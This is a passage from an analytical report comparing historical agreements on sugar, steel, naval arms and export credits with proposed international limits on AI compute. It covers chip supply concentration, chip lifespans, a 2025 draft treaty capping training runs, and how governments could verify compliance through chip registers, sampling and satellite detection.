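Quotas alone would have left the surplus mills standing, because they limited only production, and a company with a guaranteed share of the market can afford to keep an idle furnace. The closures came mainly through control of state aid. Under a Community code adopted in 1981, governments could subsidise a steel company only if it had a restructuring plan that reduced its capacity. They had to pay out all of this aid by the end of 1985, according to the European Commission (1985). In the worldwide steel talks, by contrast, governments had argued over whether a subsidy ban should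 exempt aid for closures.

Tarr's figures show what happened over the next four years. The last two columns divide his production figures by his capacity figures.

| | Capacity in 1980 (million tonnes) | Capacity in 1984 (million tonnes) | Change | Use in 1980 | Use in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Community | 202.5 | 172.9 | −15% | 63% | 69% |
| West Germany | 66.9 | 51.6 | −23% | 66% | 76% |
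| Italy | 39.4 | 37.3 | −5% | 67% | 65% |
| France | 32.5 | 28.8 | −11% | 71% | 66% |
| United Kingdom | 28.0 | 24.0 | −14% | 40% | 63% |
| United States | 153.7 | 135.3 | −12% | 66% | 62% |

The United States had no production quotas, and its companies still closed almost as large a share of their capacity, so the quotas may not explain all of the European cuts. A long enough slump will close some mills under any policy. But European mills used more of their capacity in 1984 than in 1980, while American mills used less. Europe's results also look better compared with its own recent past, when capacity grew slightly under the voluntary limits. A long strike made British utilisation unusually low in 1980, so the Community's improvement in utilisation looks somewhat larger than it was.

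Workers bore much of the loss. Employment in the Community's steel industry fell by 152,000, or about a quarter, between 1980 and 1984. Taxpayers paid for the aid, and steel buyers paid more than they would have in a free market. West Germany had a third of the Community's capacity in 1980 but accounted for more than half of the capacity cuts.

The quotas ended in 1988 and have had no successor. When steel prices fell again in the early 1990s, the Commission encouraged companies to agree among themselves on cuts of 19 million tonnes. It gave up in October 1994 after finding only 11 million, according to European Sources Online. Sáez-García and Díaz-Morlán note that the Commission also tried something similar in other industries and failed. The steel quotas were therefore an unusual success even in Europe.

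### What private cartels show

Cold-rolled stainless steel was not covered by the compulsory quotas, so in January 1983 ten European producers signed their own agreement to limit deliveries. It lasted less than six months. In 1986 they tried again, together with producers from Spain, Finland and Sweden. This agreement included fines of 125 ECU (the Community's unit of account) for each tonne above quota, rising to 250 after the first quarter. Members had to deposit promissory notes or bank guarantees so that the group could collect the fines without going to court. They could also buy quotas from one another. All of them raised prices on the day the agreement took effect. The Commission raided their offices in April 1988 and later ruled the agreement illegal.

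Private cartels are useful evidence because there have been so many of them. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed a wide range of studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found that cartels last about five years on average, but many break up very quickly while others last much longer.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study of international cartels, separated those that the authorities broke up from those that ended because members cheated, quarrelled or faced new competitors. Cartels were much less likely to break up if they had a compensation scheme, a plan for what to do when demand shifted. Suppose two companies each have a quota of 50 tonnes, but customers happen to order 60 from one and 40 from the other. Under a compensation scheme, the first company buys 10 tonnes from the second. Without one, the second has to decide whether its partner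 has cheated and whether to start a price war. About a third of the cartels in the sample had agreed on such transfers, while nearly four-fifths exchanged sales figures.

Cartels that punished suspected cheating were more likely to collapse, but punishment may not have been the cause, because cartels punish when they are already in trouble. The pattern still suggests that penalties work best as threats, and that an agreement whose members regularly have to impose them won't last long.

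Changes in how much individual companies valued the future also affected how long cartels lasted, but general interest rates did not. This fits the repeated subsidy game, in which restraint depends on each player's patience. A company close to bankruptcy has little reason to protect profits it may never earn, and a minister who expects to lose the next election is in a similar position.

Governments have one advantage over cartels: treaties are legal, so their parties can publish the limits and employ officials to check them. Most cartels are illegal, and in one study they were more likely to break up after 1995, when competition authorities began to pursue international cases more actively. However, the study covers only discovered cartels, so it may miss the best-run ones.

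### The naval treaty

In the sugar and steel agreements, governments mainly wanted to save money or jobs. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was an attempt to stop a race for power, in which each side wanted to be stronger than the others, so it is the closest of these cases to the race to develop AI. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new battle fleets. They signed the treaty with France and Italy, and its stated aims included "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament", according to the US Treaty Series' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922).

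The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The ratio was 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with about 1.75 each for France and Italy. Most of these countries were over their limits, so they scrapped many ships, as the US Navy notes in its history of the treaty. The United States gave up 15 existing capital ships and 13 that it was building, though it finished two of the 13 as aircraft carriers, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*.

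Britain and Japan welcomed a pause in building battleships but objected to the 5:5:3 ratio, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Japan was being asked to accept permanent inferiority. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the limit would also force the Americans to shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Without a limit, the much richer United States could have outbuilt Japan by far more than 5 to 3. The United States also agreed not to fortify some of its Pacific islands and cancelled plans for new facilities in Guam and the Philippines, which made its larger fleet less of a threat in Japanese waters.

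The treaty had no inspectors. Each country had to tell the others when it laid down a new capital ship and how large the ship would be. Naval attachés and spies could detect much of what went unreported, because a battleship took about three years to build and had to sit in a shipyard for most of that time. A rival that noticed one under construction could start building its own before the first was ready to fight. The treaty also had no fines, and the main consequence of breaking it would have been a new arms race.

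The weight of ships was harder to check than their number. Japan declared the cruiser *Mogami*, launched in 1934, at 8,500 tons, but it was considerably heavier. Understating a ship's weight gave that ship an advantage, but it couldn't hide a second fleet.

The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. This was its largest gap. Navies began to compete in cruisers, the largest ships whose numbers were still unrestricted, and soon built them as close as they could to the treaty's limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The United States, Britain and Japan closed much of this gap with the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which set tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

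The Washington Naval Treaty's limits lasted as long as Japan's government was willing to accept a smaller fleet. Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the treaty's ratio, and they gained influence as the army and navy came to dominate politics in the 1930s. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Less than a year later Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato*, which at more than 60,000 tons was far above the old maximum of 35,000. The treaty had delayed the race by about 14 years, but the shipyards and the rivalry remained, so the race could begin again as soon as the treaty ended.

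### Which features recur

The table gives the five answers for each agreement between governments.

| Agreement | Parties | What they counted | Who checked | Cost of a breach | Who paid for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, 1903–1913 | 9 states, later 14 | Bounties and surtaxes | National officers in factories, and a joint commission | A duty at least equal to the bounty | British sugar buyers and subsidised exporters |
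| Naval treaty, 1922–1936 | 5 states | Tonnage of capital ships | The other navies | A new building race | Shipyards and navies |
| Export credits, since 1978 | About 20 countries at first | Interest rates, fees and repayment periods | The other lenders | Matching offers and possible WTO disputes | Foreign buyers and some exporters |
| European steel, 1980–1988 | 9 states, later 12 | Tonnes produced by each company | The European Commission | Fines | Workers, taxpayers and steel buyers |
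| Fisheries, since 2025 | At least 111 WTO members | Subsidies for illegal fishing and overfished stocks | Mostly the subsidising governments | A WTO dispute | Subsidised fleets, with a small fund for poorer states |

The four older agreements covered most of the competitors that mattered at the time, and those competitors were few enough to negotiate over details. The fisheries agreement has many more parties and leaves out the main issue, which is capacity. Outsiders were a problem for the other agreements too. Members of the sugar convention could respond because they controlled access to customers that the outsiders needed, but export lenders have nothing similar to withhold from China.

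In the same four agreements, the parties could also count what they had limited, such as battleships, without having to judge one another's motives or decide what was "market-distorting". Governments relied on their own officials, company records or what they could see from outside, not on teams of foreign inspectors, and they accepted that they would miss some violations.

Penalties lasted longest when the countries imposing them also benefited. A lender that matches a rival's offer may win the contract, and sugar producers welcomed duties on subsidised competitors. But Britain had to make its own food more expensive to penalise foreign bounties, and it was the first to ask for an exemption.

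Restraint also saved most of these governments money. Finance ministries wanted to stop paying for bounties, cheap loans and battleships, and a treaty helped them overrule the industries and admirals who benefited. Steel was different because governments had to spend more to close mills. They did so under a central authority that could refuse to approve aid, and no worldwide agreement has had such an authority.

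Only the naval treaty and the steel quotas led governments to remove a large amount of existing capacity. Both set numerical limits on what each party could have or produce. The agreements on sugar and export credits limited how governments supported their exporters, and an exporter that could compete without support was free to grow.

A few cases chosen because they succeeded can't prove a rule. The shipbuilding agreement of 1994 had five signatories, precise definitions and a binding panel, and the United States still failed to ratify it. The chip arrangement between the United States and Japan had two parties and real penalties, yet it helped a third country overtake them. A small number of parties and a credible penalty may therefore be necessary but not sufficient. Timing also matters, because governments accepted the naval and steel limits after the cost of competing had become hard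 to bear. Navies were short of money after a world war, and European steelmakers had been in crisis for six years before they faced compulsory quotas.

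## How far is AI compute like steel?

Governments consider both steel and AI compute essential to growth and security, so they have reasons to pay for more of either than customers need. The two industries differ in most other respects, and even Aaronson, who made the comparison, wrote that steel and AI "could not be more different". Some differences would make an agreement to build less compute easier to reach or keep, and others would make it harder.

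### Who can make it

China made 961 million of the world's 1,851 million tonnes of steel in 2025, or 52%, according to the OECD (2026). India made 9%, Japan and South Korea together 8%, and the European Union and Britain 7%. The OECD expects South-East Asian output to rise by half by 2030, so even if all of today's large producers agreed to stop building steel plants, steelmakers could still build them elsewhere.

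Far fewer companies can make advanced AI chips than can make steel. The table gives their shares of three steps in production. The factory figures come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), and the memory figures come from Jie's *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026).

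| Step | Shares of the world market |
|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML 100% |
| Contract chipmaking of all kinds, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory, second quarter of 2026 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% |

TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher than 72.5%, because that figure includes simple chips for cars and appliances. Shares of the memory market can shift quickly. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, and Samsung had only 21% in the first quarter of 2026. But the same three companies still supply nearly all of the memory.

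This concentration makes compute easier to limit than steel. The Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and American governments could together limit how many advanced chips any buyer gets, even one that had not agreed to a limit, whereas no small group of governments has that power over steel.

The chip companies might not lose money from such a limit. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company's revenue more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its operating margin reached 80%. It earns that much because memory is scarce. Japanese memory producers also made large profits after their government told them to cut output in 1987. But each supplier would still gain by expanding while the others held back, and SK Hynix has already signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers.

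Data centres are concentrated in a few countries too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14%, so an agreement between those two governments would cover almost 90% of the clusters. By comparison, the two largest steel producers, China and India, make 61% of the world's steel.

### China's own supply

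The four governments' power over chips depends on China being unable to replace what they withhold. Chinese companies now supply more than half of the AI chips sold in the country, though Nvidia still dominates the training of frontier models, according to Li's (2026) *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect that share to rise much higher.

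Market share is a poor guide to how many chips China can make. If Chinese companies and Nvidia each sold 50 chips and new restrictions blocked 40 of Nvidia's sales, the Chinese share would rise from 50% to 83% without any increase in production. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's AI chip production was 1 to 4% of America's in 2025 and expect it to be 1 to 2% in 2026. They are probably comparing computing power. The gap in the number of chips would be much smaller, since China's main manufacturer can make millions a year.

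Chinese chips also lag in quality. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the most advanced chip made in China in late 2025, a Huawei phone processor, performed about as well as the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Revenue at SMIC, which makes the chip, rose 20% in a single quarter of 2026. China is trying to narrow the gap with immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography, an older technique than the one ASML's most advanced machines use.

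A limit imposed on China gives it another reason to build its own supply. Samsung went from newcomer to largest producer of memory chips in less than a decade. A limit that China accepted would avoid this problem, but China would have to stop trying to catch up while it was still behind.

### How long the chips last

Steel plants can run for decades. An AI chip's lifespan depends on whether it ends when the chip breaks, when it stops earning money, or when developers stop using it for their best models.

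The hardware is durable. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google's cloud business retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them. It also cites a research cluster where fewer than 1% of the chips needed replacing each year.

Developers move on to newer chips much sooner. Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last known use in training a frontier model, based on only five chip designs. The National Law Review reports that companies usually depreciate their chips over four to six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened its depreciation period for some servers, while Meta lengthened its own. Sceptics consider all of these periods too long. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of one to three years.

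Recent rents contradict the sceptics, but they were set during a shortage, when customers will pay for old chips because they can't get new ones. CoreWeave has a contract for Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip, that runs into 2029. Its chief executive said that older chips rent for as much as they did years ago, or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. In a glut, customers could get new chips, and old ones would probably lose their customers first because they do less work for the same electricity. Four years is therefore a reasonable assumption for a glut, even if it is too short for the present shortage.

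### How fast would a surplus disappear?

Suppose the world has 100 gigawatts of AI compute but customers want only 74, the same ratio of demand to capacity as in steel. Suppose also that everyone stops buying chips, demand stays the same, and owners scrap each chip at the end of its service life. How quickly the surplus disappears then depends on the chips' service life and their age when buying stops.

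| Service life | Years to clear the surplus if earlier purchases were steady | Years to clear it if purchases had doubled every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 years | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 8 years | 2.1 | 6.1 |

Suppose chips last four years and purchases doubled every year, so that owners bought about 7 gigawatts in the first year, then 13, 27 and 53. After buying stops, they scrap 7 gigawatts in the first year and 13 in the second, which leaves 80 of the original 100. Capacity falls to 74 early in the third year. Fast growth before the stop makes the surplus last longer because most of the chips are still new. If demand also grew by 20% a year, the surplus would be gone in a little over a year.

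Surplus capacity disappears far more slowly in steel than in AI compute. Rimini and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of steel mills close within 40 years. At that rate, the surplus of 640 million tonnes would take about 42 years to disappear, even if nobody built another mill.

The short life of chips makes restraint easier, because a pause in buying shrinks the stock without any government having to order a closure. It also makes surplus capacity expensive to preserve. At Foxconn's top price of $47 billion per gigawatt, keeping one gigawatt up to date would cost a state nearly $12 billion a year in new systems.

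Buildings and power connections last longer than chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that buildings, power equipment and cooling last 15 years. These account for 20 to 30% of the initial cost but take the longest to replace. A new data centre can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands. After a long pause in chip purchases, owners would still have halls with working power connections and could fill them as soon as new chips arrived. Japan's shipyards were similarly ready when the naval limits expired.

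As chips age, a safety overbuild also shrinks less than a commercial one. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, assumes that better methods halve the compute a model needs about every eight months. At that rate, chips bought today could in four years train a model that would now need 64 times as much compute. At Patel and Han's slower rate, it would be about 13 times. The chips' owners could no longer use them to compete with the leading developers, but they could train more dangerous models on them than they can now.

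### Private money

Governments keep many surplus steel mills open. Private investors pay for most AI compute, and they can stop when they expect to lose money. A commercial overbuild of compute is therefore easier to correct than a surplus of steel mills, because governments don't have to reach an agreement first.

But private funding also makes ending subsidies, the main idea of the steel talks, less useful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 5% more revenue would raise the value of a 100-megawatt American data centre by about 8.5%. If lower revenue reduces the value at the same rate, a 2% fall in expected revenue would cost the owner as much as losing the usual state tax breaks. Governments that wanted less compute would therefore have to limit what companies build with their own money, which the steel forum never tried to do.

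Investors can also return as quickly as they leave. If they leave an industry that a government considers vital, the government may replace them, as South Korea's state-controlled banks did at Hynix.

### A cap without a baseline

World steel demand has fallen four years in a row, including a drop of more than 2% in 2025, according to Groeneweg. The OECD expects production to grow by only about 1% a year until 2030. Demand for compute is growing much faster, and forecasts of it differ widely.

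Demand for compute is harder to forecast than demand for steel, which makes a cap harder to agree on. Suppose negotiators want to set a cap at the amount customers will need in three years. In steel, a pessimist might expect demand to fall by 2% a year and an optimist might expect it to rise by 1%. Their caps would be 94% and 103% of current demand, close enough to compromise. For compute, one side might expect growth of 30% a year and the other a doubling every year. Their caps would be 2.2 and 8 times current demand. The lower cap would cause a severe shortage if the optimist was right, and the higher one would restrain nobody if the pessimist was right. Each government could also choose the forecast that suited its own companies.

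Negotiators setting a cap for safety wouldn't need to forecast demand, but they would have to agree on how much compute is dangerous, which is at least as hard to estimate.

Because AI compute is still growing, negotiators could limit it by slowing new construction, without closing existing data centres. That is an advantage over the European steel quotas, which came with the loss of about a quarter of the industry's jobs. Companies that had planned to expand would still object.

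### Renting across borders

Trade remedies, which governments have used most against surplus steel, would not cover rented compute. Steel has to be shipped to its buyer, and a customs officer can charge a duty on it when it arrives. A software company in Brazil can rent chips in Texas by the hour without importing any goods. The World Trade Organization's rules on dumping and subsidies cover goods, and its agreement on services provides no comparable duties.

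*The Silicon Trojan Horse*, a 2026 blog essay, argues that Chinese companies with too much AI capacity could dump it abroad in this way, through free models, cheap access and subsidised cloud credits. It puts the cost of serving one more foreign customer near zero. That is wrong when the chips are busy, because the new customer takes time that someone else would have paid for, but it is closer to the truth when they are idle. On Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, an owner with empty racks could charge about 3% of the normal rent and still cover its running costs. A steelmaker can't cut prices that far, because it has to buy ore or scrap for every tonne.

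A government could instead put a tariff on imported servers, but this would raise costs for domestic data centres and make foreign compute more attractive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan would reduce the value of a 100-megawatt American data centre by $172 million, or a little under 2%, if sellers passed 60% of the tariff on to buyers. The owner of a data centre in Canada would not pay the tariff and could rent to the same customers.

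Renting also makes leakage easier. If one country limited its data centres, its companies could use chips elsewhere the same day, as Chinese companies already do by renting compute in Malaysia. Governments can still forbid companies to rent to particular customers, and the country where a data centre stands can inspect, tax or close it. A limit could therefore work if the main host countries took part, but customs officers could do little to stop companies from renting compute in countries that didn't.

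### The prize and the buyers

A lead in steel earns a country some profit, though little at present. Many governments expect far more from a lead in AI. Egan describes a growing consensus in Washington and other capitals that the leading country will make scientific breakthroughs, gain powerful military and intelligence capabilities, and become more competitive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare compute to oil in the twentieth century and warn that authoritarian powers with a lead could reshape the world order.

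These are American think tanks that want the United States to stay ahead, and they may overestimate what a lead is worth, but governments act on what they believe. In the subsidy game between North and South, placing a modest security value on home production was enough to double both subsidies. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power will place a much higher value on home production, and no offer of market access could compensate it for falling behind. This is probably the greatest obstacle to restraint. The same belief could also give each side a stronger reason to want limits on its rival than steel ministers ever had.

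Most countries are mainly buyers of compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find no major publicly known AI computing clusters in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea, and less than 5% of the world's total in the European Union. Many steel importers also have mills to protect, so they complain about cheap steel. A country with few data centres has little to protect and would benefit from a glut that made compute cheaper to rent. It would have reason to oppose a cap, or to host the data centres displaced by one.

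Buyers also worry about being cut off. In January 2025 the United States limited exports of AI chips to most countries. It later withdrew the limits, but Egan reports that even close allies have called for compute that doesn't come from America. These governments may want both cheap foreign compute and data centres of their own, and building those data centres would add to any surplus.

### Is arms control or fuel supply a better model?

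The steel comparison is weakest for agreements on dangerous AI. These would have to restrain profitable data centres as well as idle ones. They would involve a few rivals who fear falling behind more than losing money, and who may not be able to catch up once another is ahead. The Washington Naval Treaty dealt with a similar rivalry, and its limits on battleships were unrelated to market oversupply.

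Egan calls compute the fuel of the AI revolution. Like fuel, it is physical and comes through a narrow supply chain, so governments can control it more easily than they can control ideas. Countries that export fuel for nuclear reactors attach conditions to its use, and many buyers accept them because making their own would be expensive. Chip exporters could attach conditions too. A buyer would need new chips every few years to keep up, so if it broke the conditions, it could lose its next delivery. In return, exporters could promise worried buyers the reliable supply they want.

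The best reply is that compute is also an ordinary business. A company that gives up a gigawatt of compute loses customers, whereas scrapping a battleship saved a government money. The company's investors and the local officials who attracted it would resist cuts, as steelmakers and provinces have. The kind of local politics that keeps steel mills open also explains China's idle county data centres better than an arms race does.

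The fuel model also has a weakness, because chips aren't used up the way fuel is. A country that lost access to new chips could keep using its old ones for years. It could spend that time building its own factories, as China is doing. Export conditions work only while following them is easier than replacing the supplier.

Aaronson's comparison still partly holds despite this criticism. It depends on governments supporting an industry they consider too important to lose, and they do treat AI that way. Steel is therefore a useful guide to how a subsidised overbuild could start and who would defend it, but a poor one to how long the surplus would last or whether tariffs could contain it. The naval treaty is a closer comparison for a safety overbuild, except that the parties would be limiting something their companies sell at a profit.

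## What limits on AI compute have been proposed, and could they be checked?

Most detailed proposals would limit how AI chips are used, and a few would also limit how many chips factories make. Outsiders can find large data centres and estimate their power, but can't yet reliably tell what the chips inside are doing. A ban on large training runs would therefore depend at first on inspectors inside the data centres, or on switching chips off.

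### What governments could limit

Governments could limit subsidies, chip production, data-centre capacity or the size of training runs. Each would affect the three kinds of overbuild differently.

| Limit on | Commercial overbuild | Subsidised overbuild | Safety overbuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | Little effect where private investors pay | Reduces it directly | Almost no effect |
| Chip production | Reduces it | Reduces it | Slows its growth |
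| Data-centre capacity | Reduces it | Reduces it | Slows its growth, though newer chips do more per gigawatt |
| Size of training runs | Could make it worse | Almost no effect | Restrains dangerous use but leaves the chips in place |

A training limit could worsen a commercial overbuild because it would reduce demand for chips without reducing the supply. If training takes a third of AI compute, a ban on large runs could free up to a third of the world's AI chips. Their owners would offer them for inference, and rental prices would fall.

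*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only two would cap chip production. None of the eight would limit subsidies or the total power of data centres, partly because the survey covers only agreements against dangerous AI.

A cap on chip production could be fairly generous at first. If chips last four years, owners of 100 gigawatts of compute need about 25 gigawatts of new chips a year just to replace the old ones. The cap would have to limit computing power rather than gigawatts.

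Governments could sign a limit that takes effect only after an agreed warning sign. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Governments might find it easier to accept a limit that they hope never to use. But they would still need to install the monitoring equipment in advance, because they would struggle to register the world's chips within a week of a warning.

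### The agreement drafted in 2025

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote out a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. The treaty sets three levels of control for new training runs, according to how many calculations they take:

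- **Up to 10<sup>22</sup>:** Developers need no permission.
- **From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>:** Developers have to submit their code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Above 10<sup>24</sup>:** The treaty bans the run, unless it falls under an exception for something like medicine or self-driving cars.

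Many AI models would already exceed the upper limit when the treaty began. People could keep using them, but the treaty would ban training them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations.

These limits are strict. A recent frontier run took around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a hundred times the maximum. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times the maximum. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because training methods keep improving. They assume that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could train the equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 within the limit a year later.

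The treaty also covers chips that nobody is using for training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move the smaller ones into such sites and submit a register of every chip in them. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership. Governments would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

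The 16-chip limit is meant to match the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore do small training runs, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

Better methods would soon undermine the limit on clusters as well. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. The draft agreement therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to enforce the ban. This would be much more intrusive than a limit on chips, because inspectors would have to judge whether a researcher's idea was a forbidden improvement instead of just counting chips.

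### Inspections and penalties

A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the coalition. Both would have to agree to its decisions, and either could veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff. The council would also have to approve any "challenge inspection" of a site where a member suspects a violation. If this approval also required both countries to agree, either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft's protections for each country's own intelligence gathering, including by satellite, are meant to make up for this.

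A country that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, other members could take stronger steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its AI development. Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines for making them. Similarly, before the First World War, outsiders changed their policies to keep access to Britain's sugar market.

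The penalties would work better against small countries than against the two leaders, the United States and China, because neither could easily force the other to comply. If either broke the agreement, the main consequence would be a new race, as it was under the naval treaty. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. They suggest starting with transparency and building up to the full limits in stages.

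### Threatening China to get a deal

China has to want an agreement before anyone can check whether it complies. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both sides.

Invented scores for how much China's government likes each outcome can illustrate the reasoning: 5 for an unrestricted race, 4 for a deal on equal terms, 3 for a race in which the United States restricts China's supplies, and 2 for a deal that keeps China in second place. With these scores, China would choose to race unless the United States threatened to restrict its supplies. Under that threat, it would accept an equal deal but still reject one that kept it in second place. The United States would therefore need both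 the threat and a fair offer to get a deal.

Whether an agreement seems fair depends on what it limits. Freezing data-centre capacity at its 2025 level would leave the United States with more than five times as much as China, and many Japanese naval officers resented a ratio of only five to three under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. A ceiling on training runs would be the same for both countries, but the 2025 draft acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead, so the United States, rather than China, might refuse.

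The threat of throttling also has to be believable. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has carried out part of the threat. It could offer to relax those restrictions, but its policy is unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them robustly, and considers a middle path more likely. If Chinese officials expect half-hearted enforcement, they have less reason to fear throttling.

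China could retaliate too, as it did against the American port fees in 2025. The threat will weaken as China learns to make more of its own chips.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Verification would start in the factories, because there are few of them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips come from production lines that probably exist at only two or three plants. Inspectors could compare the records of the companies that make the processors, supply the memory and package the two together. If a packaging plant received enough memory for a million chips but shipped only 950,000, it would have to explain the difference. Some of the missing chips might be defective, but the 2025 draft would count those as working until inspectors saw them destroyed.

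Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to keep new chips under control, because nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, governments could halt its production. But Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles. China's chip factories would be the hardest case, since Beijing would have to let foreign inspectors into an industry it built to escape foreign pressure.

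A register would list each chip's serial number, location and owner after it left the factory, and inspectors could check a sample. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes several ways to do this for US chips sold abroad. Site visits are established but invasive. Inspectors could also tour a data centre by video, or tell an owner at short notice to send back particular chips. Nobody uses these requests to enforce export controls yet.

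Inspectors can detect a large diversion of registered chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose an owner has 10,000 registered chips and has secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 60 chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the owner has moved only ten, the chance falls to about 6%. Sampling is therefore good at deterring large diversions, but it usually misses small ones and can't find chips that were never registered.

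Many existing chips would be difficult to register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Intelligence services could probably find many more.

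### Finding undeclared data centres

To find undeclared data centres, analysts can look for cooling equipment in satellite images and compare the images with building permits, electricity use and company documents. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

The table shows how easily outsiders could find each site and what its owner could do there. The training times are extrapolated from the 2025 draft's figure for 16 chips. They understate how long training would take, because large clusters are harder to run efficiently.

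| Computing power, in H100s | Approximate power | Can outsiders find it? | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Very unlikely | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

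The 2025 draft's limit of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller than a site that satellites can reliably find. To find smaller sites, governments would have to depend on sales records, tips and police work. The rule would be easiest to enforce in countries whose governments wanted to enforce it, because a government that was hiding chips itself could choose not to investigate.

The table also shows how quickly a declared site could break the rules. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. The inspectors would still arrive in time to stop a run on the scale of today's frontier models, which would take days.

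Hidden chips matter most at the start of an agreement, because if inspectors track all new chips, nobody can add to a secret stock, and its chips will age. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail, because as training methods improve, a smaller site will be enough for a dangerous training run.

### What a 5% error would mean

An accurate count matters much more for a safety limit than for a market agreement. If 50 gigawatts of AI data centres opened in one year and governments missed 5% of that capacity, 2.5 gigawatts would go uncounted.

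Negotiators trying to prevent a glut could ignore this error, because their forecasts of demand would be much less accurate than their count of data centres. A few uncounted gigawatts would not change whether the industry had too much capacity.

A limit of 2.5 gigawatts is very high for a safety measure. It is about three times the power of OpenAI's data center in Abilene, one of the largest in the world. At one kilowatt per H100 chip, it could power 2.5 million chips. If they were all connected, they could in principle do 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in half a day.

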